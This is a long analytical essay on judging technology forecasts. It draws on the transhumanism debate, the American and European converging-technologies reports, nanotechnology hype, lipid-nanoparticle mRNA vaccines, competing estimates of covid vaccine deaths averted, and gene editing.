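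Richard Jones answered that a superlative vision implies a "radical discontinuity", but this did not give Wang a rule for separating superlative effects from large ones. In an earlier thread on Soft Machines, Wang had agreed that ten extra years of life would not usually count as superlative, and Jones thought it obvious that living to 1,000 would. Wang asked about 25, 50, 100 and 200 years, but Jones did not give a cut-off. Wang also pointed out that personal computers had become a million times better and 30 times cheaper in 25 years. That change would be a discontinuity to someone who had slept through those years, but only steady improvement to someone who had bought a new computer every two years.

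A distinction can be useful even if its boundary is blurred. People can tell a village from a city without agreeing on the population at which one becomes the other. But there is a worse problem with using size to separate large effects from superlative ones, because Carrico, who coined the term, accepted that technology was already bringing "big, sweeping, radical change".

Wang and Jones made more progress when they argued about electricity. Wang suggested that a power grid rebuilt with carbon nanotubes might cut energy use and losses by 90%. Jones replied that Britain's grid lost a little less than one gigawatt in transmission, about the output of a medium-sized coal power station. Wang answered that less than a third of the energy used to generate American electricity reached customers. Jones pointed out that most of the loss happens in the power stations, because thermodynamics limits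 how much heat a turbine can turn into work. Better cables can't recover that energy. Once they knew where the losses occurred, they no longer needed to decide whether the new grid was superlative.

So it is more useful to classify arguments than outcomes, and doing so also avoids classifying people. The Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon agreed with Carrico that superlative talk is nonsense, but denied that transhumanism depends on it (Cannon 2009, in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*).

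### Six questions for a forecast

1. *By what steps would it happen?* In a discussion of drugs that are supposed to sharpen healthy minds, *The value and pitfalls of speculation about science and technology in bioethics* recommends that writers state their assumptions and check them against research from several fields. An ethicist who assumes that such a drug works can look up whether it does.
2. *How large is the effect, and when would it come?* Sparrow (2007), in *Revolutionary and familiar, inevitable and precarious*, found that public debate about nanotechnology runs on contradictory stories about how new it is and whether anything could stop it. A forecaster who gives a size and a date can't switch between such stories. Wang did this when he offered to bet that products using a certain superconducting circuit would sell for at least $20 million a year by the end of 2013.
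3. *What would it cost, and who would adopt it?* Jones objected that a list of plausible technologies leaves out the social and economic conditions that determine whether anyone uses them.
4. *Who gains and who loses?* Carrico wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in how its costs, risks and benefits are shared out. A forecast of average income can hide this. If ten people earn 10 each and their total income doubles to 200, one of them might now earn 119 and the other nine only 9 each.
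5. *What would show that the forecast is wrong?* Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, listed possible symptoms of failure. Ambitious software projects would collapse more and more spectacularly, demand for better chips would fall, and chip makers would slow down even without a physical barrier. The spread of AI coding at the leading laboratories since then points the other way.
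6. *Does everything depend on one event?* Jones worried that people who expect nanofactories to make everything for nothing will see no point in developing cheap solar cells. James Fehlinger, Carrico's ally, thought that if one event decides humanity's whole future, people can justify anything in its name.

An argument that answers these questions well is non-superlative, however large the effects it predicts. The questions don't give Wang a sharp boundary, because an answer can be more or less complete, but readers who disagree about transhumanism can agree on whether a forecast includes a date. The questions also give a partial answer to Wang's question about what to do. If a forecaster has left something out, that doesn't show the forecast is false, but people should ask for the missing information before they spend much money or give up other plans.

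### Four hard cases

*Nuclear weapons.* In August 1939 the atomic bomb was as extreme a prospect as most that transhumanists discussed in 2007. *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939) nevertheless described it soberly. Einstein thought it almost certain that physicists could soon achieve a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium, but "much less certain" that the reaction could be used to make powerful bombs. He wrote that one bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port and some of the land around it, but might be too heavy for an aircraft. He asked for a go-between who would keep the government and the physicists in touch, raise money for experiments and help to secure a supply of ore. He gave no date or cost for the bomb itself.

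Frisch and Peierls (1940) estimated in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* that a bomb would explode with the force of about 1,000 tons of dynamite, and that separating enough uranium would take several months in the best circumstances. The memorandum was a good non-superlative case, yet the Hiroshima bomb, more than five years later, was roughly fifteen times as powerful as the one it described.

H. G. Wells had already imagined atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. His bombs kept exploding for days, by a process that no physicist of the time could have checked, and the war they caused led to a world government and a far better life for everyone. As a forecast, the novel does badly on the questions about mechanism and about a single decisive event. But atomic bombs were eventually built, and Wells was right that aircraft could drop them, which Einstein had doubted.

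In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to eradicate smallpox worldwide within ten years. "Eradication" is as absolute a word as "immortality", but the plan had a mechanism. The vaccine gave long-lasting protection, the virus survived only in people, and the rash made cases easy to find, so health workers could vaccinate everyone around each case. Finding the virus living permanently in wild animals would have shown that the plan could not work. The last natural case occurred in October 1977, less than a year after the deadline, and the campaign had cost about $300 million.

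A sober, specific forecast can also fail. The organisation had also launched a campaign against malaria, in 1955, and its mechanism looked nearly as good. Workers would spray houses with the insecticide DDT until mosquitoes stopped passing the parasite on. But mosquitoes became resistant, money and political support ran short, and in 1969 the organisation gave up worldwide eradication as an immediate goal.

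Severe climate change is an extreme outcome that can be given a size and a rough probability. The claim that the climate will "collapse" and finish civilisation includes neither. Carbon dioxide traps heat by a well-understood mechanism. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that doubling the amount in the air would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, and very likely (a chance of at least 90%) by between 2°C and 5°C. The chance that a doubling would cause more than 5°C of warming is therefore at most 10%.

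Jones complained that the transhumanist vision had hardly changed in 15 years. A commenter on Soft Machines replied that the warning about climate change had hardly changed since 1958 either, and that this was no reason to disbelieve it. The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because scientists had collected decades of measurements that supported the climate warning, while hardly anyone had tested molecular manufacturing.

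Suppose machines can do every job, including building more machines. Machines worth $100 produce $40 of goods a year, repairs take $10, and the owners spend the remaining $30 on new machines. The economy then grows by 30% a year and becomes nearly 14 times as large in a decade. At 3% a year, the same growth would take 89 years.

The model has a clear mechanism and size, and it is easy to see how changing an assumption changes the answer. If the owners consume half of the $30, for example, growth falls to 15%. But the model doesn't estimate how likely machines are to become able to do every job, or when, and it doesn't explain how people who live on wages would earn a living. An economist who publishes it as a conditional result hasn't made a superlative claim, but a journalist who then reports that 30% growth is coming is treating the condition as certain to be met.

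### Roko's objection

The blogger Roko thought that criticism of this kind was an attack on long-term thinking. He argued that people have to skip over technical details to picture a world with far more advanced technology, and that most of their interesting claims will be wrong. He recommended collecting many bold scenarios, much as a statistician runs a simulation many times with different random inputs. Ten very different pictures of the world in fifty years give some idea of the range, which one person's picture can't do. Like "Utilitarian", he warned against waiting for certainty before preparing.

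The six questions apply when somebody says that a thing will happen or that other people should spend money on it. Roko would be right if anyone used them to decide what people may imagine. Nobody in 1900 could have explained how a nuclear reactor would work, and a rule against imagining new sources of energy would have been foolish.

Jones replied that he objected to transhumanists having one fixed vision of the far future and expecting it soon, not to thinking about the far future itself. The best-known predictions were for the next 25 years or less, not much beyond the 15 years that Roko regarded as Jones's short-term horizon. This answers Roko's point about details, because a forecaster who expects nanofactories by 2025 can't excuse the lack of a design by saying that he is thinking about the distant future. Roko himself admitted that some of the dates were far too optimistic.

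The charge of having only one scenario is harder to assess. Wang denied it, but he described the technologies on his lists as "50 different paths" to a similar kind of result, so they were many routes to one future. Vinge is a better counterexample. Eight months before the dispute, he had described three futures without a singularity:

- a return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, which could end in catastrophe
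- a golden age in which the population falls peacefully and everyone lives well
- a long cycle in which civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers.

He found the cycle much more plausible than the golden age.

Carrico also wanted people to work with many scenarios that reflected the limits of each point of view. He accepted models, imagination and foresight on that condition, in the comments under Amor Mundi's *A Superlative Schema* (2007). He and Roko were closer on this point than their tone suggests.

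Vinge's talk also weakens Roko's claim that bold scenarios and long-term thinking belong together. Vinge said that events after a singularity would be as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm, which makes long-term thinking impractical if one is coming. He thought planning more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal if no singularity happens.

### Discounting instead of dismissing

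"Utilitarian" had used the example of HIV drugs to argue for discounting uncertain outcomes instead of dismissing them. A commenter on Amor Mundi described a choice where such discounting applies. Health officials must divide money between preventing the deaths of five-year-olds and of fifty-year-olds, and the right division depends partly on how long each group can expect to live.

Suppose a five-year-old and a fifty-year-old would both normally live to 80, so that saving the child adds 75 years of life and saving the adult adds 30. Suppose also that there is some chance that medicine will let today's children live to 1,000 but come too late for people who are already fifty.

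| Chance of living to 1,000 | Expected years gained by saving a child | Compared with saving an adult |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75 | 2.5 times as many |
| 1% | 84 | 2.8 times |
| 10% | 167 | 5.6 times |
| 100% | 995 | 33 times |

If the true chance of thousand-year lives is 1%, an official makes only a small mistake by treating it as zero but an enormous one by treating it as certain. If the chance is 10%, ignoring it would more than halve the estimated value of saving a child.

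This method only works if the outcome has a finite size. Any fraction of an infinite life is still infinite, so a promise of literal immortality would outweigh everything else at any probability above zero. "Utilitarian" agreed that literal immortality was radically unlikely ever to be achieved. Huge finite outcomes cause a similar problem, because nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance. If a thousand trillion lives could be saved, the first chance would be worth a million lives on average and the second only a thousand.

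Fehlinger thought that putting numbers on such things gave a false sense of precision. When "Utilitarian" pressed him for one, he offered "a fat zero" as the chance that a lone enthusiast would accidentally create an AI over the Christmas holidays. "Utilitarian" agreed about that case but gave better odds to a serious project with plenty of talent and money. The lone enthusiast's near-zero odds are little evidence about such a project. Fehlinger is right that a single figure can mislead, but a range avoids most of the problem. If the officials can say only that the chance is between 0% and 1%, they already know that it hardly affects their budget.

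Fehlinger also quoted Bertrand Russell's advice to act only on what is probably true if a mistake would be utterly disastrous. Russell's example was burning heretics. "Utilitarian" objected that this would rule out most political action, because one person's efforts almost never change a policy. But a wasted letter to a politician isn't a disaster, so Russell's rule allows it, and it would also allow inexpensive research on AI safety. Drastic measures are different because they can do great harm if the forecast behind them is wrong. Suppose a measure would save 100,000 lives if a forecast with a 2% chance is right, and kill 3,000 people if it is wrong. On average, it would save 2,000 lives and kill 2,940 people.

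Einstein came to regret his letter. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes him as saying he would never have "lifted a finger" if he had known that Germany would fail to build the bomb. He was right about the physics, but he wrote because he feared that Germany would build the bomb first. A forecaster has to make separate estimates of the chance that a technology will work and the chance that a particular country will build it first.

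### Leaving the extremes out

Vinge told his audience that he still considered the singularity the most likely future, barring a catastrophe. He set it aside for the evening because it might not happen and the other futures were worth planning for. A non-superlative case for NBIC can also leave the intelligence explosion out of its premises, so that people who disagree about it can examine the rest of the argument together.

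Suppose a forecaster gives an intelligence explosion a 10% chance and estimates that, without one, the four technologies will triple average incomes by 2070. Even much better evidence for the tripling would not change the 10%, because she never used the tripling to argue against an explosion. An explosion might leave people far worse off, so the tripling is not a minimum for her forecast as a whole.

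## How American and European reports assessed the four technologies

Before Carrico and Jones challenged the transhumanists, official bodies in America and Europe had argued that the four technologies would have very large effects, and none relied on an intelligence explosion. They disagreed about what brings the technologies together, with the Americans emphasising the nature of matter and the Europeans emphasising a purpose that people choose.

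### Unity at the nanoscale

The American report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), came out of a workshop that Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge of the National Science Foundation organised in December 2001. *Technology Assessment on Converging Technologies* (Berloznik, Casert and colleagues, 2006) traces part of the idea to NASA's Ames research centre, which had already combined biology, nanotechnology and information technology in its mission. Roco and Bainbridge added cognitive science.

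They proposed a mechanism with two parts. First, everything material consists of atoms and molecules, so engineers who can arrange matter at the nanometre scale can in principle treat a nerve cell, a drug and a transistor as the same kind of problem. Second, the four fields supply one another with tools. Computers made it possible to map the human genome, and the brain inspired neural networks. Nanotechnology gives biologists finer probes and chip makers smaller components.

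The four technologies do exchange tools. The unity of matter proves much less, because two problems can involve the same atoms and have little else in common. For example, a novel and a tax form may be printed with the same ink on the same paper, but a better printing press won't improve the writing of either.

Roco and Bainbridge expected faster progress from combining the fields in pairs, in threes and all together. Four fields allow eleven such combinations, and a fifth would raise the number to 26. But we can't tell from these numbers how many of the combinations are useful.

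Their stated aim was to improve the mental and physical performance of individuals. Many of the proposals were ordinary medical research, such as targeted cancer therapies, artificial organs and implants to make up for lost memory. But the same volume also raised the prospect of "world peace", "universal prosperity" and a science that people could use to predict how societies behave and correct them before anyone did serious harm.

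Some passages contain both kinds of proposal. One contributor imagined a new sense that would let people "gulp" a book, immediately adding everything in it to their memory. In the same passage, the contributor acknowledged that work on new senses had barely begun and named cochlear and retinal implants as promising directions. A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical signals and sends them to a nerve that normally carries sound. Nobody knew how the brain stores the contents of a book, so there was no similar way to put a book into someone's memory.

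In *Of Visions, Dreams and Nightmares*, Coenen, Rader and Fleischer objected that most of the American report's visions depended on cognitive science, yet the report as a whole contained least about what that science could and could not do. They also found hardly any assessment of risks. They credited the Americans with starting a useful discussion and noticed that a second volume, in 2004, discussed democratic choice much more. One contributor to that volume still called the use of human enhancement to shape societies inevitable.

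### Choosing the goal first

The European Commission appointed its own group of 25 experts, chaired by the historian Kristine Bruland. Nordmann (2004) wrote up the group's conclusions in *Converging Technologies*, which defined the term as technologies and bodies of knowledge "that enable each other in the pursuit of a common goal".

On this definition, the fields involved depend on the goal. A Norwegian researcher had proposed "converging technologies for salmon-productive aquatic environments", which would bring together salmon genetics, environmental science, economics and three other fields, but not nanotechnology. The definition also avoids suggesting that convergence is a force that carries society along. Separate fields that happen to borrow from each other don't count as converging unless someone sets a goal.

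The group included the social sciences for practical as well as ethical reasons. For example, mobile phones had spread very differently in Portugal, Finland and Poland, even though the technology was the same. Nordmann also argued that engineering from the molecule upwards is limited when a problem has no purely physical basis. Emotional responses, some illnesses and meaning may depend on how people live together. A patient whose sensors show perfect health might feel even worse, because the sensors can't detect what is wrong.

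The group therefore recommended engineering *for* the mind, which means giving people better tools and information, instead of engineering *of* the mind, which means altering the brain itself.

The Europeans still expected enormous effects, and they linked each one to a danger:

- Sensors and computers would disappear into buildings and everyday objects, where people might not know who controlled them or how to switch them off.
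- Engineers would be able to propose a technical fix for almost any problem, which could persuade people that they no longer needed to protect nature or consume less.
- Machines would support human decisions, and people might gradually lose the skill and the responsibility to make their own.
- Treatments would fit each patient's genes, but longer lives, lost jobs and a wider gap between rich and poor could destabilise society.

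The group warned separately about autonomous weapons and asked for a strict line between military projects and European research on convergence.

Its most original contribution is a short science fiction story about brain implants that give healthy people instant access to expert knowledge. In the story, 5% of the implants never work and another 5% stop working within three months. Half of the remaining users can consult the implant while doing something else, and the other half have to stop and concentrate. So only about 45 of every 100 buyers get what they hoped for, and a few suffer brain damage. Another company already sells a wristband that people can talk to and that provides all the same services, and the implants fail commercially.

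The percentages are invented, but the story illustrates an obstacle that both enthusiasts and opponents of enhancement tend to miss, which is that people may choose not to use a technology that works because another is cheaper and safer.

To decide what to fund, the group wrote four scenarios for Europe in 2020. They differed in whether public resistance mattered, whether governments encouraged cultural diversity, and whether economic growth came before social and environmental justice. Research on health, education and communications looked worthwhile in all four. Energy and the environment mattered too, but the group expected more disagreement about them. Roko and Carrico both recommended using several scenarios at once, and this is a sensible way to do it. But all three differences concern politics and society, so the scenarios can't be used to judge which research would be worth funding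 if the technology itself disappointed.

The group's 16 recommendations included workshops and conferences to bring researchers together around particular goals, and a permanent observatory to monitor research on convergence around the world. Social scientists would work alongside the engineers from the start. The group also wanted every proposal compared with low-tech alternatives, such as a new law or a change of habits, a test few technology forecasts include.

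### The parliamentary assessments

The European Parliament then asked five technology-assessment institutes for an independent view. Berloznik and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed four prominent thinkers and reported on a debate in June 2006 between members of parliament and 13 experts.

They found that convergence had begun, and gave examples from industry. Genomics researchers had discovered biomarkers, chemical signs of disease that scanners could show with special contrast fluids, so scanner makers needed to understand biology. General Electric took over a biotechnology company in 2004, Siemens bought a molecular-imaging company in 2005, and Philips formed an alliance with a drug company. A Japanese firm that made toothbrushes in the 1970s had moved into precision plastics and then into chips for analysing DNA. These cases are good evidence of convergence because the companies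 were risking their own money. The cases don't show that the products would have large effects.

Berloznik and colleagues judged the visions of technological "Heaven" and "Hell" speculative. Transhumanists and their opponents both assumed exponential development and radical change, but the research was much more mundane. Berloznik and colleagues still credited both sides with putting the subject on the political agenda.

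The experts at the debate were also sceptical of exponential growth. Hugo De Man expected chips to reach physical limits within 10 to 20 years, and added that all exponential growth eventually reaches a limit. The second remark is true, but it can't be used to predict when growth will stop or how far it will go first. Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*, said that even if chips kept improving exponentially, society might not be able to cope with change any faster than that of the previous century.

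Coenen worked for the German parliament's technology-assessment office, which published his report on converging technologies in 2008. The report mainly surveys the debate and the policies that governments had adopted, so it contains little that later events could confirm or refute. In their earlier article, Coenen and colleagues argued that convergence was already taking place in "ambient intelligence", the building of computers and sensors into people's surroundings, but that the science behind many of the American visions would very likely not exist in the foreseeable future. The 2006 assessment made a similar distinction.

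### Mechanism, size and obstacle

Three of the questions from the checklist for forecasts are enough to separate the claims in these reports.

| Claim | Mechanism | Size | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct links between brains and machines transform factory work (American report) | A fast connection of unspecified design | Not given | Little discussed |
| World peace and universal prosperity (American report) | A unified science of matter, mind and society | The whole world | Little discussed |
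| Self-monitoring replaces most hospital care (European group) | Chips take thousands of measurements and software gives advice | Hospitals keep only injuries and some surgery | Anxiety, and illness with social causes |
| Local renewable sources supply Europe's energy (European group) | Buildings generate, store and share power | Nearly all demand, within a century | Local conditions and public disputes |
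| Scanners show disease at the level of molecules (2006 assessment) | Contrast fluids reveal biomarkers | Not given | Scanner makers lacked biological knowledge |
| Machine intelligence far exceeds the biological kind (Kurzweil, quoted in 2006) | Growth in computing power, then a merger with machines | Billions of times, by the mid-2040s | None given |

The European group does best here, though the table makes it look slightly better than it was. It offered the hospital example as something that might happen and immediately described how it could go wrong. Elsewhere the group was less careful. It said converging technologies were certain to shape daily life in Europe, which is so vague that it could hardly turn out false. It also gave no figures for how much longer people would live, how many jobs would disappear or what any of its projects would cost.

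Kurzweil's claim shows why a forecast needs more than a size and a date. It is more precise than the European experts' forecasts, and people will be able to check it in the 2040s. But it doesn't name an obstacle, so readers can't tell what would have to go right before then.

### The forecasts in 2026

Roco and Bainbridge thought many of the American report's visions could be within reach in twenty years, or about 2022, with the right decisions and investments. The European group wanted its first results by 2020.

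| Forecast or goal | Due | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast links between brains and machines transform factory work and control cars (American report) | About 2022 | Not met |
| Wearable sensors make everyone more aware of their health and surroundings (American report) | About 2022 | Partly met |
| Control of genes brings great benefits, and people come to agree about the ethics (American report) | About 2022 | Some benefits, no general agreement |
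| Convergence becomes a priority of European research (European group) | 2007–2009 | Not met |
| Technology greatly reduces Europe's language barriers (European group) | 2020 | Largely met |
| Chips reach physical limits (De Man) | 2016–2026 | Partly met |

The American report's forecasts about the brain were its least accurate. In clinical trials, small numbers of paralysed people have controlled computers through implants. This matters a great deal to them, but implants have not transformed factories. Some cars now drive themselves, but they use cameras, other sensors and learned software instead of signals from a driver's brain. Healthy people who want expert knowledge use a phone or a watch. The European story about the wristband therefore described the outcome better than the American forecast, although the story was meant only as a warning against easy assumptions.

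The forecast about sensors was more accurate, though "everyone" was an overstatement. Many people wear watches that measure their pulse and sleep, but few of these watches detect pollutants. This was also the least dramatic of the three American forecasts, since it required smaller and cheaper versions of devices that already existed.

The European group chose a good goal for language technology but was partly wrong about how to reach it. It proposed a joint effort by specialists in information technology, nanotechnology, linguistics, cognitive science and social science. Machine translation became good mainly because developers trained neural networks on enormous collections of text, and linguistic theory contributed less than the group expected. Nanotechnology did contribute, through chips whose smallest parts measure a few nanometres. The group also believed that Europe led the world in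 the field, but American companies developed many of the leading systems.

De Man was partly right. Making transistors smaller has become slower and much more expensive, but computing power has kept growing quickly because manufacturers improved chips in other ways and customers bought many more of them.

Six forecasts are too few to rank the reports reliably, and whoever picks them can influence the result. But the two American forecasts that came partly true, about sensors and genes, started from methods that already worked, while the one that failed needed a way to read and write information in the brain.

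### Goals and surprises

The European group's central proposal, to make convergence a priority of European research within three to five years, also failed. By 2006, De Man was complaining that he found far too little about convergence in plans for the next research programme. Umberto Guidoni, a member of the European Parliament, explained that the programme had ten areas and that anything falling between them had difficulty getting accepted.

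One argument against setting goals first is that a committee can choose only among problems and methods it already knows about, while research often produces something nobody asked for. The group chose the treatment of obesity as one of its three model projects and suggested putting tiny tags on food products, modelling what people eat and giving them digital assistants to track it. The most effective new treatments turned out to be drugs that imitate a gut hormone and that companies had first developed for diabetes.

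Nordmann had tried to answer this worry in advance. He wrote that companies left to themselves tend to make faster and cheaper versions of existing products, and that a demanding goal can provoke more original work. He said the goals should be broad challenges rather than narrow tasks. The group also proposed a second procedure, starting with existing research and looking for goals it might serve. A team using this procedure could have noticed that a diabetes drug made patients lose weight, but it could not have listed the drug before somebody discovered it.

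At the 2006 debate, Bostrom and the computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel criticised the European system of research funding. Bostrom described having to assemble partners from different parts of Europe and then spend much of the project writing reports. Bibel doubted that someone like Einstein would ever apply for such funding. Besides the planned programmes, he wanted money for individual researchers with new ideas. Guidoni agreed that the existing system favoured applications over knowledge.

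The criticism also applies to the American report, because a committee chose its goal of "improving human performance" too. That goal was broad enough to let researchers follow unexpected findings, but it also allowed almost any promise. A goal helps more when the means of reaching it already exist. The smallpox campaign had a vaccine and mainly needed to deliver it, whereas progress on obesity in 2004 required a discovery, and nobody on the committee could have known which laboratory would make it.

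## Large effects from nanotechnology and biotechnology

While the European group was planning research around common goals, British scientists and engineers assessed nanotechnology on its own in *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), a joint report by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. They expected many benefits, and also called for public debate, rules to limit exposure to nanoparticles, and urgent research into whether these particles harm health or the environment. The title uses the plural because the working group thought different industries would use various methods for different purposes.

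Five years later the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009) collected opinions on the report. Anthony Seaton, who had been in the working group, described how the group assessed the risks. Physicists dealt with "grey goo", the fear that self-copying machines would consume the planet, from first principles. The medical risks were harder to assess because nobody fully understood how such small particles affect human cells, so the group reasoned from particles that people had already breathed in. It compared carbon nanotubes to asbestos fibres, and rounder nanoparticles to those in polluted air.

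In the foreword, the safety researcher Andrew Maynard wrote that he didn't know of anyone the new materials had harmed. This is weak evidence of safety, because harm can take decades to appear, as with cancer caused by asbestos. He described progress as incremental and thought the recommendations were as relevant as ever, partly because people had ignored some of them. The working group had wanted a ban on using free nanoparticles to clean up groundwater until more was known, but 45 sites worldwide were releasing them into soil or groundwater. The group had also failed to predict how many consumer products would contain nanoscale silver.

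Investors had expected much more. According to Time, a fund of nanotechnology shares closed in 2014 after underperforming the main American share index in seven of the previous eight years. Many companies dropped "nano" from their names and now call themselves materials, semiconductor or drug companies. Harper writes in *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?* that the bubble contained real tools, materials and customers as well as inflated numbers, and that the mistake was to treat them all as one thing. Counting methods can also inflate the size of a market. If a million cars sell for $30,000 each and each has $30 worth of nanoparticles in its paint, the nanotechnology market is worth $30 million if one counts only the nanoparticles, or $30 billion if one counts the whole cars.

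Richard Jones criticised scientists for their part in the hype. In an essay reprinted on Soft Machines, he quoted a plan by America's National Cancer Institute that linked nanotechnology to the goal of "eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015". The plan never promised this, but a careless reader could easily think it did. Jones still saw "huge promise" in nanoscale medicine, and expected increasingly sophisticated devices for delivering drugs to diseased cells.

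In his forecast for the *Observer*, Jones also expected new ways of making solar cells to provide cheap low-carbon energy on a large scale. Solar power did become very cheap, but mainly because Chinese factories learned to make ordinary silicon cells in enormous numbers. He was right about the effect and China's importance, but largely wrong about how it would happen. His forecast about drug delivery was more accurate.

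### Fat bubbles and messenger RNA

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries a gene's instructions to the ribosomes, which make proteins. An mRNA vaccine contains the instructions for one protein of a virus. The body's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. But enzymes quickly destroy unprotected RNA, cell membranes keep it out, and foreign RNA itself triggers an immune response that can cause inflammation and stop cells from making the protein.

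*A Historical Overview on mRNA Vaccine Development* (Verbeke, Cheng and Cullis, 2025) traces the solution to basic research on cell membranes. In the 1960s Alec Bangham and his colleagues found that fatty molecules in water form closed bubbles, now called liposomes. In 1978 two studies showed that liposomes could carry mRNA into cells. Nobody pursued the method, because the bubbles captured too little RNA, the cells made too little protein, and nobody could manufacture the product on a large scale.

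Fats with a positive charge hold RNA better, because RNA is negatively charged, but the early ones were toxic in the body. Semple, Leone and colleagues (2022), in *Lipid Nanoparticle Delivery Systems to Enable mRNA-Based Therapeutics*, explain how chemists solved this in the 1990s with fats that change their charge:

1. In acid the fats are positive, so they wrap themselves around the RNA and form particles less than 100 nanometres across.
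2. In the blood they are neutral and do much less harm.
3. A cell swallows the particle into a small compartment, which then turns acid.
4. The fats become positive again, break open the compartment and release the RNA.

Chemists tested hundreds of such fats. In one series of experiments, the dose that halved the amount of a target protein fell from more than 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight to 0.005, at least a 2,000-fold improvement. Engineers also learned to make uniform particles by rapidly mixing the ingredients in a T-shaped tube, a method that works at factory scale. Semple and colleagues work for Acuitas, a company that sells this technology, but the particles' later performance in large trials supports their account.

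Meanwhile Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman found that slightly altering one of the four chemical letters of RNA kept it from triggering the immune reaction. The first drug to use the new particles, Onpattro, reached patients in 2018. It treats a rare inherited disease with a different kind of RNA, which switches a gene off. When covid appeared, developers therefore had a working carrier, a way to manufacture it and some evidence of its safety in people. They had two authorised vaccines within a year, but the first experiments with mRNA in liposomes had taken place 42 years earlier.

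The vaccines depended on nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, but cognitive science contributed nothing important. Scientists used computers to read the virus's genes and sent the sequence to developers over the internet in January 2020.

Pieter Cullis, a pioneer of lipid nanoparticles, said in *A matter of time* (World Pharmaceuticals, 2021) that once people know which protein they want, a medicine can be ready in a couple of months, whereas an ordinary drug often takes 15 years. But those couple of months cover only making the medicine, not testing it. Verbeke and colleagues list mRNA vaccines against two other viruses, RSV and cytomegalovirus, that reached the last stage of trials. American regulators approved the RSV vaccine in 2024, but the cytomegalovirus vaccine failed in 2025. Even with good delivery, researchers still have to find out which protein will protect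 people.

### How many deaths the covid vaccines prevented

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, simulated the epidemic in 185 countries with and without vaccines. They estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021 based on officially reported covid deaths, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths, which are deaths above the normal number for the time of year. The higher estimate is 63% of the deaths they would have expected without vaccines.

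Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2024), in *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination during 2020-2024*, reached only 2.5 million for a period almost four years long. HealthDay (2025) reports the same figure, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million, from the version that appeared in a medical journal in July 2025. Their method multiplies four numbers for each age group:

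Deaths prevented = people vaccinated × share who would have caught the virus × share of infections that kill × effectiveness of the vaccine

Fairly small disagreements about each number can have a large combined effect. Among a million old people, vaccination saves 3,000 lives if 20% would have caught the virus, 2% of infections kill and the vaccine prevents 75% of deaths. If the figures are 50%, 4% and 90%, it saves 18,000.

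The gap is widest for the period before the Omicron variant spread in late 2021. Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that vaccines prevented about 1.1 million deaths in that period, roughly a thirteenth of the lower of Watson and colleagues' estimates. They assumed that only 20% of the people in question would have caught the virus by then without a vaccine. They also think that Watson and colleagues overestimated how deadly infections were, especially for old people, and relied on measurements of vaccine effectiveness taken before protection faded.

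Watson and colleagues assumed that, without vaccines, people would have mixed as much as they actually did. But many rich countries relaxed restrictions because people had been vaccinated. Without vaccines, governments would probably have kept more restrictions and frightened people would have stayed at home, so the estimate for those countries is likely too high. Watson and colleagues also counted the protection of people whose neighbours were vaccinated, which Ioannidis and colleagues left out. This explains little of the gap, because 79% of the 19.8 million came from direct protection.

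Watson and colleagues' margin of error for their lower estimate, 13.7 to 15.9 million deaths prevented, doesn't include uncertainty about what would have happened without vaccines. Ioannidis and colleagues cite a European study which estimated that vaccines saved 1.6 million lives in 34 countries by March 2023. Watson and colleagues' lower estimate for the World Health Organization's European region, which includes more countries, is 4.3 million in one year, which suggests that Watson and colleagues' total is too high. Ioannidis and colleagues also cite another modelling study, which estimated that vaccines prevented 620,000 deaths before Omicron, or 2.1 million after allowing for unreported deaths, but even 620,000 is a large effect.

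Both totals include all types of covid vaccine, so neither measures the effect of mRNA alone. Billions of doses contained inactivated virus or used a harmless virus as the carrier. The effect of the nanoparticles is the difference between what happened and what would have happened with only the other vaccines. If those could have prevented 70% of the same deaths, the nanoparticles would account for the remaining 30%, or about 0.8 million lives on the main estimate of Ioannidis and colleagues and 5.9 million on the higher estimate of Watson and colleagues.

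Many people also had no access to a vaccine. By December 2021, 69% of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, but under 4% of people in low-income countries. Watson and colleagues estimated that reaching 20% coverage in every low-income country would have prevented 45% more deaths there, and reaching 40% would have prevented 111% more. These gains would have required more doses, better delivery and people willing to accept them, but no scientific discovery.

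### Fewer drugs per dollar

American drug approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell from more than forty in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad cites this fall as another case of ideas getting harder to find.

Jack Scannell and colleagues, who published these figures in 2012, gave several other reasons for the decline. A new drug has to improve on all the old ones, which remain on sale and become cheap when their patents expire. Regulators ask for more evidence than they did in the 1950s. Companies also came to rely on testing huge numbers of molecules in simple laboratory experiments that often fail to predict what happens in patients. Better science could improve those experiments, but new drugs would still have to compete with excellent old ones. The decline stopped in about 2010, so it isn't inevitable.

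The number of approvals also doesn't measure how much each drug achieves. By this measure, the two mRNA vaccines against covid count the same as two slightly improved blood pressure pills.

### Gene editing

In 2012 researchers showed that CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, could cut DNA at a place they chose. Britain approved Casgevy, the first medicine based on CRISPR, in November 2023, and the United States approved it a month later. It treats sickle-cell disease and a related blood disorder. Doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, and a factory edits them to make a form of haemoglobin that people normally stop making after birth. The patient has chemotherapy to destroy the remaining stem cells and then receives the edited ones. In the main trial, 29 of 31 sickle-cell patients had no severe pain crises for at least a year.

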